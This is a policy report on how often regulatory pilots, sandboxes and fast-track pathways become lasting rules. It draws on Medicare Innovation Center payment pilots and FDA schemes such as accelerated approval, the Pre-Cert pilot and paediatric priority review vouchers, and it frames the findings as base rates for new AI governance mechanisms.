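# How often regulatory pilots, sandboxes and fast-track pathways become lasting rules, and what that implies for new AI governance mechanisms

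## What pilots, sandboxes and fast-track pathways are, and how to count what becomes of them

Regulatory pilots, sandboxes and fast-track pathways let a government introduce a form of oversight on a limited basis, before or instead of an ordinary rule that binds everyone from a fixed date. Regulators use them in medicine, finance, energy and transport, and more recently for artificial intelligence. Some last for decades, while others close after a year or two or stay open with hardly any users. How earlier schemes ended can help indicate whether a newly announced scheme for overseeing AI will still matter in five years, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as a scheme and what counts as lasting.

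"Mechanism" is the general word for any pilot, sandbox, pathway, voluntary pledge or new institution whose survival can be counted in this way.

### The three kinds

A pilot is a time-limited trial that a government runs to decide whether to adopt a rule, payment method or procedure more widely. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), which reviewed government pilots for the British Cabinet Office, describes one on home buying. Buyers in England and Wales learned important facts about a property only late in the transaction, which delayed sales or made them fall through. Officials wanted sellers to put together a pack of searches, proof of title and a report on the building's condition before putting a home on the market. They tried the idea on 159 privately owned homes and 30 new plots, through 31 estate agents' offices, to inform their decisions on a national scheme.

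A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which selected firms test a product for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed or with tailored guidance. Attrey, Lesher and Lomax (2020), in *The role of sandboxes in promoting flexibility and innovation*, put the usual time limit at 6 to 24 months. One of their examples is a drone scheme that the US Federal Aviation Administration announced in May 2018. Companies, each with a state, local or tribal government as partner, could apply to fly drones in ways that US airspace rules forbade, such as at night or to deliver food. The agency chose ten of 149 applicants and let them fly for 30 months, each inside a defined area.

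The sandbox became a distinct regulatory tool at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in 2016, according to the think tank CIPL (2025), and then spread to other sectors and countries. Definitions vary. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Regulatory sandboxes and experimentation clauses* (2020) require that a sandbox run for a limited time in a limited part of a sector, with supervision and safeguards. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) defines a sandbox by its relaxed rules, but notes that some sandboxes relax no rules and offer only supervision and closer dialogue. In September 2026 the European Commission was still proposing a common framework because Europe had no common approach, Europalov reports.

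A fast-track pathway is a quicker or lighter route to approval for products that meet set conditions. For example, a town council might approve a small house extension within a week if the drawings follow a standard template, and send every other application to the full planning committee. A pathway may have no end date, so it is easy to mistake an unused one for a settled part of the law.

Official names do not reliably show which kind of scheme is which. The drone scheme worked as a sandbox but was called the Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration Pilot Program. In Britain, Jowell found that departments called schemes pilots when ministers had already fixed both the policy and how it would be delivered, and gave real trials names like "pathfinder" or "trailblazer". Jowell wanted to reserve "pilot" for a rigorous early evaluation that could still change the policy, but this usage did not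 catch on. Eighteen years later, the Cabinet Office's *Testing and piloting services* (2021) observed that piloting had come to mean many different things across government. When counting schemes, it is therefore safer to sort them by how they work than by title.

### Why governments choose them over an ordinary rule

The respectable reason to run a pilot is that the regulator doesn't know what a rule would do. *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), a recommendation to US agencies from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), starts from the point that an agency can learn what a rule does only if some people or places live under it and others do not. Suppose a regulator is considering requiring employers to enrol staff in a retirement savings plan by default. It could ask a few large companies to enrol a random group of employees automatically and let the rest sign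 up themselves, then compare how much each group saves. If automatic enrolment makes little difference, the regulator has avoided imposing it on every employer in the country.

Speed can also be a reason to run a pilot or to skip one. A small launch is faster than a national one. The British government hurriedly began its New Deal for Communities, a programme for particular localities, in 29 areas, and worked out a piloting strategy only by the time it added fifty more. But waiting for a pilot's results is slow, and some of the officials who spoke to Jowell's team regarded pilots as a luxury once a minister had announced a policy. As a result, governments often start a pilot early but decide without waiting for its results. PIRU, a British policy research unit, summarises Jowell's review as finding that many pilots either had no evaluation or had one that reported after the decision.

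Pilots also reduce political risk for ministers, since a flaw found in 31 estate agents' offices is much less embarrassing than the same flaw found nationwide. A pilot can also win over doubters, and Jowell thinks the home-sale packs might not have been politically possible without a successful trial. Less creditably, ministers can use a pilot to delay a decision, hoping that the money or political will turns up later or that the problem goes away.

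*Why Policy Experiments Never End*, by the economist Scott Wallsten for the Technology Policy Institute, goes further and argues that politicians use the word "experiment" mainly when opponents would block a permanent programme. The main case is a band of radio spectrum that the US Federal Communications Commission opened to commercial users while the military kept priority. Cable companies and mobile carriers wanted different licence terms, and several commissioners got past the dispute by presenting the scheme as an experiment that they could revisit. More than a decade later, the two sides still could not agree on how to measure success, and firms that had invested under the existing rules were warning the commission not to change them. Users and investors organise within months, but good evidence takes years, and by then ending the scheme means taking something away from them. This is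 one case, and Wallsten picked it because it shows the effect unusually clearly, but if the argument is even partly right, a scheme's survival is weak evidence that it worked.

The last reason is missing legal authority. A regulator may lack the power to change a rule for everyone but have the power to exempt a few firms temporarily. Lawmakers often grant that power in an experimentation clause, which lets the authority be flexible case by case for a test. Without such a clause, the agency may be able to run only a scheme that relies on volunteers, like the retirement savings trial. Sometimes even a trial needs new law. ACUS tells agencies to seek authority from Congress where they need it, and the OECD tells regulators not to launch a sandbox until they know they can lawfully grant the exemptions. If a pilot rests on borrowed or temporary powers, making it permanent will take a statute that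 the pilot itself did not need.

### Four ways to end up, and a stricter test

Most mechanisms end up in one of four conditions.

- **Scaled.** The government makes the mechanism permanent, or extends it to everyone it was meant to cover. Britain tried its Education Maintenance Allowance in selected areas, compared them with similar areas that did without, and then extended the allowance nationally.
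- **Stalled.** The mechanism still exists or is formally open, but hardly anyone uses it, or nobody ever decides what to do with it.
- **Absorbed.** It ends as a separate scheme, and parts of it carry on in another programme or law. Britain piloted an Earnings Top-Up for several years until an election brought in a government that preferred a tax credit and a minimum wage. The lessons of the pilot went into the design of those later policies.
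- **Withdrawn.** The government cancels it, a court strikes it down, or it lapses without a successor. The US patent office ran its After Final Consideration Pilot 2.0 from 2013 and let it expire in December 2024, citing concerns about recovering the administrative costs through fees.

The patent pilot also shows how much a pilot's classification depends on when it is counted. The office repeatedly extended the pilot but never made it permanent. Someone counting in 2020 would have had to call it stalled, meaning its future was undecided, but by 2025 would call it withdrawn.

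Deciding whether a scheme was absorbed or withdrawn also takes judgement. Earnings Top-Up disappeared, and one could reasonably call its successors different policies that happened to benefit from its data. Lewis (2002) faced the same difficulty in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, which counts a US government agency as dead if it lost its name, location and function, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere, but not if it was only renamed or transferred whole. Many of these dead agencies would therefore count as absorbed on the list above.

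"Scaled" is a fairly easy standard to meet, because a government can make something permanent with one signature. To count as durable, a regime must have no end date, be in use, and have survived at least one change of political or agency leadership.

A hypothetical health ministry opens a fast-track pathway for hearing-aid apps in 2019, for a two-year trial. In 2021 it removes the end date, and a new government that takes office in 2023 leaves the pathway alone. By 2025 two companies have applied. The pathway meets the tests of having no end date and surviving a change of leadership, but fails the test of use. Someone who reads only the regulation will classify it as "scaled", even though the number of applications would put it under "stalled". If instead forty companies a year were using the pathway under a regulation due to expire in 2026, it would still not be durable, because somebody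 would have to act to keep it in force. Whoever is counting needs to set a threshold for "use" before looking at the cases, or they will tend to adjust it to get the result they expect.

Good evidence supports the leadership test, at least for agencies. Lewis followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and estimated their hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate rose by about 67% when the president came from the opposite party to the president under whom the agency began. The effect on pilots could well be larger, because an agency with a building and a payroll is presumably harder to close than a pilot with a web page, but Lewis's data leave out small programmes and so cannot show whether it is.

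### Base rates and the choice of denominator

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given way, and the reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable. For a new AI sandbox, the reference class might be earlier AI sandboxes, financial sandboxes, or every supervised testing scheme in any industry. Earlier AI sandboxes are the most similar, but there are few of them and most are recent. Including every supervised testing scheme provides many more cases, though many have little in common with AI. No single class is correct, but a forecaster who tries two or three will at least learn how much the answer depends on the choice.

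Even within one class, the share of schemes that become permanent can be calculated in several ways. Suppose governments announced 10 schemes and launched 8. Of those 8, 3 are still running and 5 have finished, and 2 of the finished schemes became permanent.

| Denominator | Calculation | Share made permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes announced | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Schemes launched | 2 of 8 | 25% |
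| Schemes finished | 2 of 5 | 40% |

All three figures are correct, but they apply to different questions. Someone reading a press release about a new scheme needs the first denominator, because the scheme may never open. Once it has opened, the second or third becomes relevant. An advocate who quotes 40% on the day of the announcement is using a correct figure, but it is twice the rate given by the first denominator.

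Most of the difficulty in counting comes from the three schemes that are still running. Dividing by 10 or 8 counts them as failures for now. If all three become permanent, the share of announced schemes that have become permanent will rise from 20% to 50%. Dividing by 5 leaves them out, which gives a reliable rate only if slow schemes become permanent as often as quick ones. They may not, because a government that badly wants a policy may adopt it before the trial ends, while a pilot that nobody wants to defend or cancel can run for a decade.

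Nor does being alive today mean much for a young scheme. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of termination for US agencies peaked five years after their creation. If pilots behave at all similarly, a two-year-old scheme that is still running has not yet reached its most dangerous period. The usual statistical remedy is to estimate the risk year by year and let each case contribute only the years for which one has observed it. (How to turn such a risk into a forecast for a new AI mechanism is a separate matter.)

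The unit of counting matters as much as the denominator. Suppose a sandbox admits 20 firms, 15 of them later get a licence, and the regulator then closes the sandbox for lack of money. The success rate is 75% if we count firms, but zero out of one if we count schemes. Regulators tend to publish the rate for firms, which is a good measure of whether the sandbox helped its participants but doesn't measure whether the sandbox lasted.

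One can also count how many rules change. The OECD warns that a successful test means only that the test ran as planned, and that the regulator may still refuse to allow the product on the market. It adds that sandboxes rarely lead directly to new regulation and tend instead to change guidance and advice. A sandbox can therefore run for years and satisfy many firms without changing the underlying rule.

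### Why memory overstates survival

All of this requires a complete list of cases, which people seldom have. They think first of famous schemes, most of which are famous because they lasted. A scheme that a minister announced but never launched has no participants, no evaluation and often no closing notice, so the "10" in the invented example is usually the hardest number to find. A sample drawn from memory or a quick search will therefore overstate how often schemes survive.

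This happened in the study of US agencies. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. He found that only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had gone, which supported a common belief that government agencies last more or less for ever. But as Lewis pointed out, Kaufman's method missed any agency that opened and closed between those two years, such as one created in 1935 and closed in 1950. Lewis instead used an appendix to the US government's official manual that lists the agencies closed since 1933, and found that 251 of 426 agencies had ended by the close of 1997. (The article gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.) The difference in method explains only part of the gap between 15% and 59%, because Kaufman also looked only at executive departments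 and at an earlier period.

Lewis suspected that people believe agencies are immortal for the same reason, since they remember the old agencies that still exist and have forgotten the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board. Most countries have no such appendix for pilots. Jowell recommended that Britain set up a central electronic store of pilot reports, so that officials could look up past failures as easily as past successes.

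## Medicare payment pilots in the United States

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some people with disabilities. Its payment pilots are easier to count than most because, since 2010, one office, the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, has run dozens of them under one law and has had to publish an evaluation of each. The Center is part of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. According to *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, the Center had tested 70 pilots by January 2025, and CMS had expanded four of them.

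Four is low for an office that started with so many advantages. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave the Center $10 billion for 2011 to 2019 and another $10 billion for each decade after that, so its funding doesn't depend on a yearly vote. The act also lets the health secretary expand a successful pilot nationwide by regulation, without a new statute. CMS cannot require a pilot to look cost-neutral before it starts, and nobody can challenge a decision to change or end a pilot in court.

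### From an idea to a national rule

Medicare traditionally pays a separate fee for each service, which rewards doctors and hospitals for doing more. Many of the Center's pilots, which it calls "models", test alternatives, such as a single target price for a hip replacement and the next three months of care.

Ideas for pilots come from the Center's staff, other agencies, doctors' groups and sometimes Congress, and many never become pilots. Between 2017 and 2020 a federal advisory committee reviewed 28 outside proposals and recommended 20 for testing or other consideration. The Center has tested none in full, though it credits nine with influencing six of its pilots.

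If an idea survives, staff write a proposal with a design and an evaluation plan, and CMS's Office of the Actuary estimates its effect on federal spending. CMS, the health department and the White House budget office must all approve it. The Center then spends 18 to 36 months building computer systems and signing up participants. The pilot usually runs for less than ten years, and the Center reviews its results annually. Once testing has begun, the law requires the Center to change or end a pilot unless it finds that the pilot saves money without harming care, or improves care without costing more.

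A pilot must pass a similar test for the whole country before it can be expanded. The health secretary must determine that a national version would either save money without harming care or improve care without raising spending, and that it would not limit anyone's benefits. The Chief Actuary of CMS must also certify that it would not increase net spending. Officials told GAO that the actuary certifies a pilot if its national version has a 90 to 95 percent likelihood of reducing spending. By that standard, a payment method with a 75 percent chance of saving money would not be certified, even though it might be well worth adopting.

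The law also allows CMS to expand a pilot that improves care at no extra cost. CMS has never expanded one mainly for that reason, partly because it designed its early pilots to save money and its evaluations measured little about patients' experience.

### The four expansions, and a fifth

In 2015, the Pioneer Accountable Care Organization pilot received the first certificate. An accountable care organisation is a group of doctors, hospitals and other providers that takes responsibility for the cost and quality of a set of patients' care. If that care costs less than a spending target, the group keeps part of the difference, and in Pioneer it could also lose money if the care cost more. Pioneer saved Medicare $384 million in its first two years. CMS then moved some of Pioneer's features into the Medicare Shared Savings Program, the permanent scheme for such organisations, and Pioneer closed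 in 2016.

The second was a diabetes prevention programme, which coached people with prediabetes to eat better, exercise and lose weight. It saved $2,650 per person over 15 months, and CMS launched a national version in 2018.

In the third pilot, ambulance companies sought Medicare's approval before providing repeated non-emergency trips, for example to take a patient to dialysis. This saved about $1 billion over five years. CMS began expanding the pilot in 2020 and had extended it to every state by August 2022.

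The fourth pilot adjusted payments to home health agencies in nine states based on the quality of their care, and it saved $949 million between 2016 and 2020. The national version, which started in 2022, is compulsory and covers about 12,000 agencies.

The four expansions had different outcomes. The ambulance and home health schemes fully scaled and now operate across the country. Pioneer is closer to "absorbed", since it ended and parts of it carried on elsewhere. The diabetes programme is open nationwide and has no end date, but few people use it. Only 4,848 Medicare patients had taken part by 2021, according to CBO (2023), a Congressional Budget Office review of the Center. The national version had also produced no evidence of savings. By early 2025, 928 organisations had signed up as suppliers, so at least on paper a shortage of places to enrol does not fully explain the low uptake. A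 forecaster in 2016 should have predicted that the diabetes pilot would expand but that few people would use it.

CMS added a fifth on 31 July 2026, when it announced that most hospitals would have to join a national version of its joint replacement pilot from January 2028 (CMS, 2026). The pilot, which ran from April 2016 to December 2024, gave each hospital a target price for a joint replacement and the next 90 days of care. The hospital received a bonus or owed Medicare money depending on how its spending compared with the target. The pilot saved more than $100 million.

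The actuary's certificate for this expansion shows what "expected to save money" can mean. In *Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion*, Spitalnic (2026) began with the pricing formula. Medicare will set targets up to 2% below expected spending, with the smallest discounts for the best hospitals, and the average discount is 1.3%. Limits on how much a hospital can win or lose cancel about half of this discount. After smaller adjustments, Medicare saves 0.6% even if no hospital changes how it treats patients.

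The evidence that hospitals would change their behavior was much weaker. Spending per operation in the pilot fell by an estimated 3.4% relative to comparison hospitals, but the pilot over-sampled expensive areas, where there was more to cut. For a nationally representative group, the estimate dropped to 1.6%, with a p-value of 0.47. If the pilot had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance nearly half the time. The actuary therefore certified the expansion largely because the formula saves a little money by itself and higher spending looked unlikely.

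### Which rate to use

All four expansions came from the 46 finished pilots. GAO lists another 24 pilots as active in January 2025, but two of them are the national versions of the home health and diabetes programmes, whose original tests are among the 46. Dividing four expansions by the total of 70 gives 5.7%, but that total counts both programmes twice, and there were only 68 distinct pilots.

| Pilots counted | Expanded | Rate |
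|---|---|---|
| All 70 on GAO's list | 4 of 70 | 5.7% |
| Without the two national versions | 4 of 68 | 5.9% |
| Finished by January 2025 | 4 of 46 | 8.7% |
| The same 46, adding joint replacement | 5 of 46 | 10.9% |
| Adding nine pilots due to end in 2025 | 5 of 55 | 9.1% |

The most useful range for how often completed Medicare pilots become lasting rules is about 9 to 11%. The exact figure depends on debatable choices. For example, GAO counts the round of grants that included the original diabetes programme as a single pilot, and counting each grant separately would lower the rate.

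Some of the active pilots may still succeed. Ten of them had started in 2022 or later, and the first four certificates came three or four years after their pilots began, though the one for joint replacement took ten years.

However, the list leaves out pilots that the government announced but never ran. There were at least three, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments Regarding New and Existing Payment Models* (2025). The first Trump administration proposed to tie Medicare's payments for some drugs to prices abroad, and CMS rescinded the rule in December 2021. In March 2025 the Center dropped two more drug pilots before they started. An estimate for a newly announced pilot should therefore start somewhat below the rate for pilots that launched.

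### Why so few expanded

CBO estimated that the Center also raised federal spending by $5.4 billion between 2011 and 2020, because it spent $7.9 billion running pilots that reduced spending on care by only $2.6 billion (figures are rounded). Six of 49 pilots with published evaluations produced statistically significant savings.

In 2010 CBO expected the Center to save money because it assumed the Center would keep finding pilots that worked and expand them at a steady pace. The pace slowed after the first two certificates. The resulting error grows quickly over time. For 2021 to 2030, CBO's 2010 method would have predicted net savings of $77.5 billion, but its 2023 forecast was a net cost of $1.3 billion. CBO greatly overestimated how many pilots would spread, even though it had studied the record of earlier Medicare pilots first.

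CBO and GAO both put much of the blame on voluntary participation. Suppose Medicare offers clinics a target of $10,000 per patient and lets them keep half of anything they save. A clinic whose patients already cost $9,000 will join and collect $500 per patient without changing anything, while a clinic whose patients cost $11,000 will stay out if joining means paying a penalty. Medicare then pays a bonus and gets no savings. The Center often makes this selection bias more expensive by offering generous terms to attract enough participants.

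Healthcare organisations that join a pilot can also leave it. GAO examined 18 finished pilots with final evaluations and found that the share of participants that dropped out ranged from 0 to 78%. Some left because they had lost money or expected to, and others cited paperwork, mergers or a move to another payment scheme. In several pilots, those that left tended to be small.

A later pilot, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement Advanced, lost even more of its participants. It set target prices in advance for whole episodes of care, and in its early years the targets were so generous that bonuses exceeded the savings. CMS changed the pricing method in 2021, which made the pilot affordable for Medicare but unattractive to participants, and about a third of them left the following year. Spitalnic reports that fewer than 10% remained by 2025.

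Voluntary participation can't be the whole explanation, though, since GAO classes three of the first four expanded pilots as voluntary. The Center also ran many pilots at once, sometimes in the same hospitals, and their incentives could conflict. Some primary care pilots may have ended too soon, because preventive care can take years to reduce hospital bills. Three other pilots achieved net savings during testing but were not certified, for reasons that included low participation.

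### Influence without expansion

Officials at the Center object that expansions are a poor measure of its achievements. Its director told a congressional subcommittee that every pilot had produced important lessons, including those that failed the test for expansion (Fowler 2024, *CMMI Testimony on Evaluating the Shift to Value-Based Care*). A claim this broad is hard to check, but some of the evidence for it is specific.

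CMS has made parts of several pilots permanent. One pilot paid small and rural accountable care organisations in advance so they could hire staff and buy equipment. CMS added a version of these payments to the Shared Savings Program in 2023, and 19 new organisations were receiving them in 2024. CMS also added another pilot's measure of patients' social needs to its hospital quality reporting, and moved a patient safety pilot's technical assistance into a permanent improvement programme.

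Congress has sometimes done the same. After a pilot lowered the price of insulin, Congress gave everyone with Medicare drug coverage a similar benefit, according to CMS's *2024 Report to Congress*. It also made permanent a pilot that paid for immune globulin treatment at home.

These five pilots are all among the 46 that had finished by January 2025. With the five that were expanded, they bring the total that influenced permanent Medicare policy to at least 10 of 46 (22%), twice the rate for expansion alone. The true share could be higher, because officials gave these five only as examples. But this standard is much looser than expansion, since it counts a single new item in a hospital's quality report the same as a national payment system.

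Other pilots led to new pilots. GAO found that nine of the 24 active pilots were successors to earlier ones. Two of the nine are the national versions of the home health and diabetes programmes, already counted as expansions. In March 2025 the Center announced that it would end another four by the end of that year. One of the remaining three, the bundled payments pilot that lost over 90% of its participants, was also due to finish in 2025. Being a successor evidently does little to keep a pilot from ending. The Center nevertheless started two more successors in 2025 and 2026.

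The pilots may also affect care outside Medicare. A hospital that changes how it discharges patients after a knee replacement will probably do so regardless of who pays. CBO cites two studies of the joint replacement pilot that found similar changes among patients the pilot did not cover, and it acknowledges that its cost estimate misses such effects. The estimate also leaves out any savings in the Shared Savings Program that might have come from lessons learned in the pilots.

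Estimates of those savings depend on the comparison used. *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the programme returned $2.5 billion to Medicare in 2025, its best result so far. Such annual totals usually compare spending with the programme's own targets. CBO gives more weight to comparisons with similar patients outside the programme, because an organisation can beat its target without spending less than it otherwise would have. Studies that made this comparison generally found small net savings, and it is unclear how much of them to credit to Pioneer.

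### The 2025 terminations and the turn to compulsory pilots

On 12 March 2025, less than two months after a change of president, the Center said that it would close four pilots early, at the end of the year. CMS expected its changes to save $750 million but did not publish its method. The Congressional Research Service set out what evaluators had found about each pilot:

- **Primary Care First** had increased Medicare spending by 1.3% without reducing hospital stays. It closed a year early.
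- **End-Stage Renal Disease Treatment Choices**, a compulsory kidney care pilot, had made no difference to spending or to the growth of home dialysis. It closed a year and a half early.
- **Maryland Total Cost of Care** had saved Medicare a net $689 million. It closed a year early, and Maryland was to move to a similar pilot open to several states.
- **Making Care Primary** had started in July 2024 and had no evaluation yet. It closed nine years early.

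The first two decisions are what the law requires when a pilot doesn't work, and Maryland's pilot had a successor program to move into. But Making Care Primary ended before anyone could have known whether it was working. The two drug pilots that the Center abandoned at the same time had come from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office. A third pilot from the same order, for cell and gene therapies, survived. Politics clearly mattered, consistent with what Lewis found for US agencies, but official advisers had also been urging the Center since 2021 to run fewer and simpler pilots.

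The Center is also making more of its pilots compulsory. Only two of the 24 pilots active in January 2025 were compulsory, and one of those was the home health expansion. The Center began a compulsory pilot on kidney transplants in July 2025 and another on five types of surgery in January 2026, and it plans one for specialist doctors in January 2027. Compulsory participation prevents hospitals from joining only when they expect to profit and from leaving when they start to lose money, which is largely why hospitals dislike it. *Medicare finalizes 2.3% hospital inpatient pay raise for 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that hospitals objected to the compulsory joint replacement scheme when CMS made it final.

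Medicare's surgery payment pilot does not guarantee large savings. In *Simulating the Impact of the Transforming Episode Accountability Model*, Zhou, Buxbaum and Ryan (2026) assumed that hospitals would cut spending by $500 per episode. Medicare would then save $2.6 million in 2026 and $46.6 million in 2030, which is negligible next to its total spending on hospitals.

CMS expanded two of the three earlier pilots that were wholly or partly compulsory, home health and joint replacement, and closed the third, kidney care. That record is better than average, but three cases are too few to give a reliable rate. CMS may also have made participation compulsory where it was already fairly confident of the result.

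## Pilots and faster routes to approval at the US Food and Drug Administration

One law lets the Innovation Center start payment pilots and expand the ones that work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States, has no comparable law for trying out new ways to approve them. It has relied on its own regulations, its general powers and occasional acts of Congress. Its record can therefore help test the common explanation that some schemes last because they had firmer legal authority. Four schemes begun between 1992 and 2025 provide relevant evidence, but they are too few and too well known to supply a base rate.

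### Accelerated approval for drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug normally has to show that it helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, which can take many years. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an earlier sign that the drug works, called a surrogate endpoint, if the disease is serious and patients lack good alternatives. RAPS's *Accelerated Approval in Oncology* quotes the official description of this measurement as "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". In cancer, the surrogate is often tumour shrinkage.

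Suppose a company gives a lung cancer drug to 100 patients whose earlier treatment has failed, and tumours shrink in 35 of them. The company might have that result within a year, but showing that patients live longer would take a comparison group and several more years. The FDA can approve the drug on the early result, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial while it sells the drug. The FDA converts the approval to a full one if the trial shows a benefit, and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

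The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway by regulation in 1992, when people with AIDS were demanding quicker access to new drugs. Congress put similar terms into a 1997 law on fast-track drugs, and in 2012 it wrote accelerated approval itself into statute. The pathway's main weakness is that once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry a trial that might lead to its withdrawal. By May 2017 the FDA had approved drugs for 93 cancer uses this way, and RAPS reports that companies had not finished the follow-up studies for 40% of them, though some of those approvals were recent.

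In June 2021 the FDA used the pathway to approve Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug with an initial price of $56,000 a year. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), a white paper from a US institute that assesses the value of medicines, describes the fierce debate that followed. In December 2022 Congress tightened the rules. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the progress of these trials twice a year, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing an approval.

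Most accelerated approvals that reach a decision become full ones. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval*, the FDA granted 344 between 1992 and 2024 and converted 189 of them (55%). The count treats each use of a drug separately, because one drug can have many. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda had about 18 accelerated approvals by February 2024, of which 14 had become full approvals and two had ended (Clinical Leader, 2026). The consultancy Precision AQ (2026) also found that more than half of accelerated approvals had converted and that withdrawals were uncommon. Its count runs to December 2025 and excludes vaccines and gene and cell therapies.

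*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 (61%) had full approval, 31 (19%) had lost their approval and 34 (20%) were undecided. Among the decided cases, 77% had full approval. That share is probably a little higher than the final one will be, because withdrawals took longer than conversions to full approval (a median of 3.8 years against 3.1), so the undecided group may contain a disproportionate number of future withdrawals.

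Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* that the median time for a cancer drug's accelerated approval to convert to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years. Some of this drop could come from leaving out approvals that have not yet converted, since an approval granted in 2022 can appear among the conversions of 2024 only if it converted quickly.

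Full approval doesn't necessarily mean that a drug prolongs life, because the FDA can also confirm a drug on other measures, such as how long a cancer goes without growing. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* looked at 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020. The FDA had confirmed 51 of them, but only 27 of the 90 had evidence that patients lived longer. 30 had no such evidence, and for the other 33 the answer was unknown.

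All these rates describe individual approvals, so they are weak evidence of whether the pathway itself will last. On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew one approval of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca because its confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival (Attobrah, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, 2026). The same month, it granted accelerated approval to a new drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM*, 2026). Some withdrawals are expected under the pathway, because some surrogates turn out to be poor predictors of clinical benefit. If the FDA never withdrew an approval, there would be more reason to worry about the confirmatory trials.

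The pathway has no end date, remains in regular use and has outlasted six changes of president. It is a durable regime.

### Vetting the developer instead of the software

The maker of an app that detects irregular heartbeats may want to update it every few weeks, but the FDA reviews medical devices product by product. In 2017 the agency began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could vet the developer instead.

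*FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) describes the pilot's design. The FDA would first appraise how well a company managed quality. It would then decide which of the company's products needed review before sale, give those a shorter review, and monitor how the software performed in use. A company that passed the appraisal might then be able to release a low-risk app without prior review.

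As early as October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA questioning its legal authority to run such a scheme. US law sorts medical devices by type and risk and sets conditions for each type, but it has no category for products from trusted companies.

The FDA limited formal use of the pilot to an existing route called De Novo, which is for new types of device that pose a low or moderate risk. When the agency accepts a device through De Novo, it also sets conditions that later devices of the same type must meet. If a pilot company had got a heartbeat app approved on the pilot's terms, competitors outside the pilot would have had to meet those terms too. Under the law at the time, the FDA therefore could not guarantee that the pilot would affect only its participants, as a pilot is supposed to.

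Only nine companies took part, which further limited what the agency could learn. Staff reviewed old applications to see whether a company's appraisal could replace some of the documents about its software. They found two useful formats, a brief statement that the company had passed and a detailed report on the whole appraisal. A medium-length summary was the least useful. Lenz points out that the detailed report might take as much work as the documents it was meant to replace.

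The main result was that the FDA was not yet comfortable identifying any low-risk devices for which the appraisal alone would be enough, because devices and the tests they need vary so much. The agency ended the pilot in September 2022. Its page on the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, concludes that modern devices could benefit from a new approach to regulation, "which would require a legislative change". But the final report gave no details of what the law should contain, so Congress had no concrete proposal to take up.

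The FDA describes Pre-Cert as completed. This report counts it as withdrawn because it ended without a successor, although a pilot that shows an idea isn't ready has partly succeeded.

### A voucher with an end date

In 2012 Congress created a reward for companies that develop drugs for rare childhood diseases. When the FDA approves such a drug, the company can receive a priority review voucher, which cuts the target time for reviewing a different drug from ten months to six (GAO, *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs*, 2020). The company can also sell the voucher to another company. One sold for $350 million in 2015 (Brennan, *Pediatric Priority Review Vouchers on the Chopping Block as Reauthorization Stalls*, 2016).

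The rare paediatric disease voucher has always had an end date. The original law set new awards to end one year after the third voucher, which meant 17 March 2016. RAPS's *Bill Would Make Permanent FDA's Rare Pediatric Voucher* describes a 2015 proposal to remove the limit, but Congress kept moving the date instead. The amendment notes to the US Code, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, record each change.

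| Law passed | New end date |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | 30 September 2016 |
| September 2016 | 31 December 2016 |
| December 2016 | 30 September 2020 |
| October 2020 | 11 December 2020 |
| December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |
| December 2020 | 30 September 2024 |
| September 2024 | 20 December 2024 |
| February 2026 | 30 September 2029 |

Five of these eight extensions added less than seven months, including one that added a week. From December 2016 until the latest renewal, the law also let a drug earn a voucher for about two more years after the end date if the FDA had formally designated it as a drug for a rare childhood disease before then.

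Congress often put the extensions into spending bills, which exposed the programme to unrelated disputes. In December 2024 negotiators from both parties agreed to renew it until September 2029. Tobolowsky and Sasinowski (2024) report in *The Sun Has Started to Set on the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority* that the spending bill ran into political trouble and, with a government shutdown hours away, Congress passed a version without the renewal and many other provisions. The first end date then passed, but the programme lapsed only in part. Under the second stage, drugs already designated could still earn vouchers if the FDA approved them by 30 September 2026.

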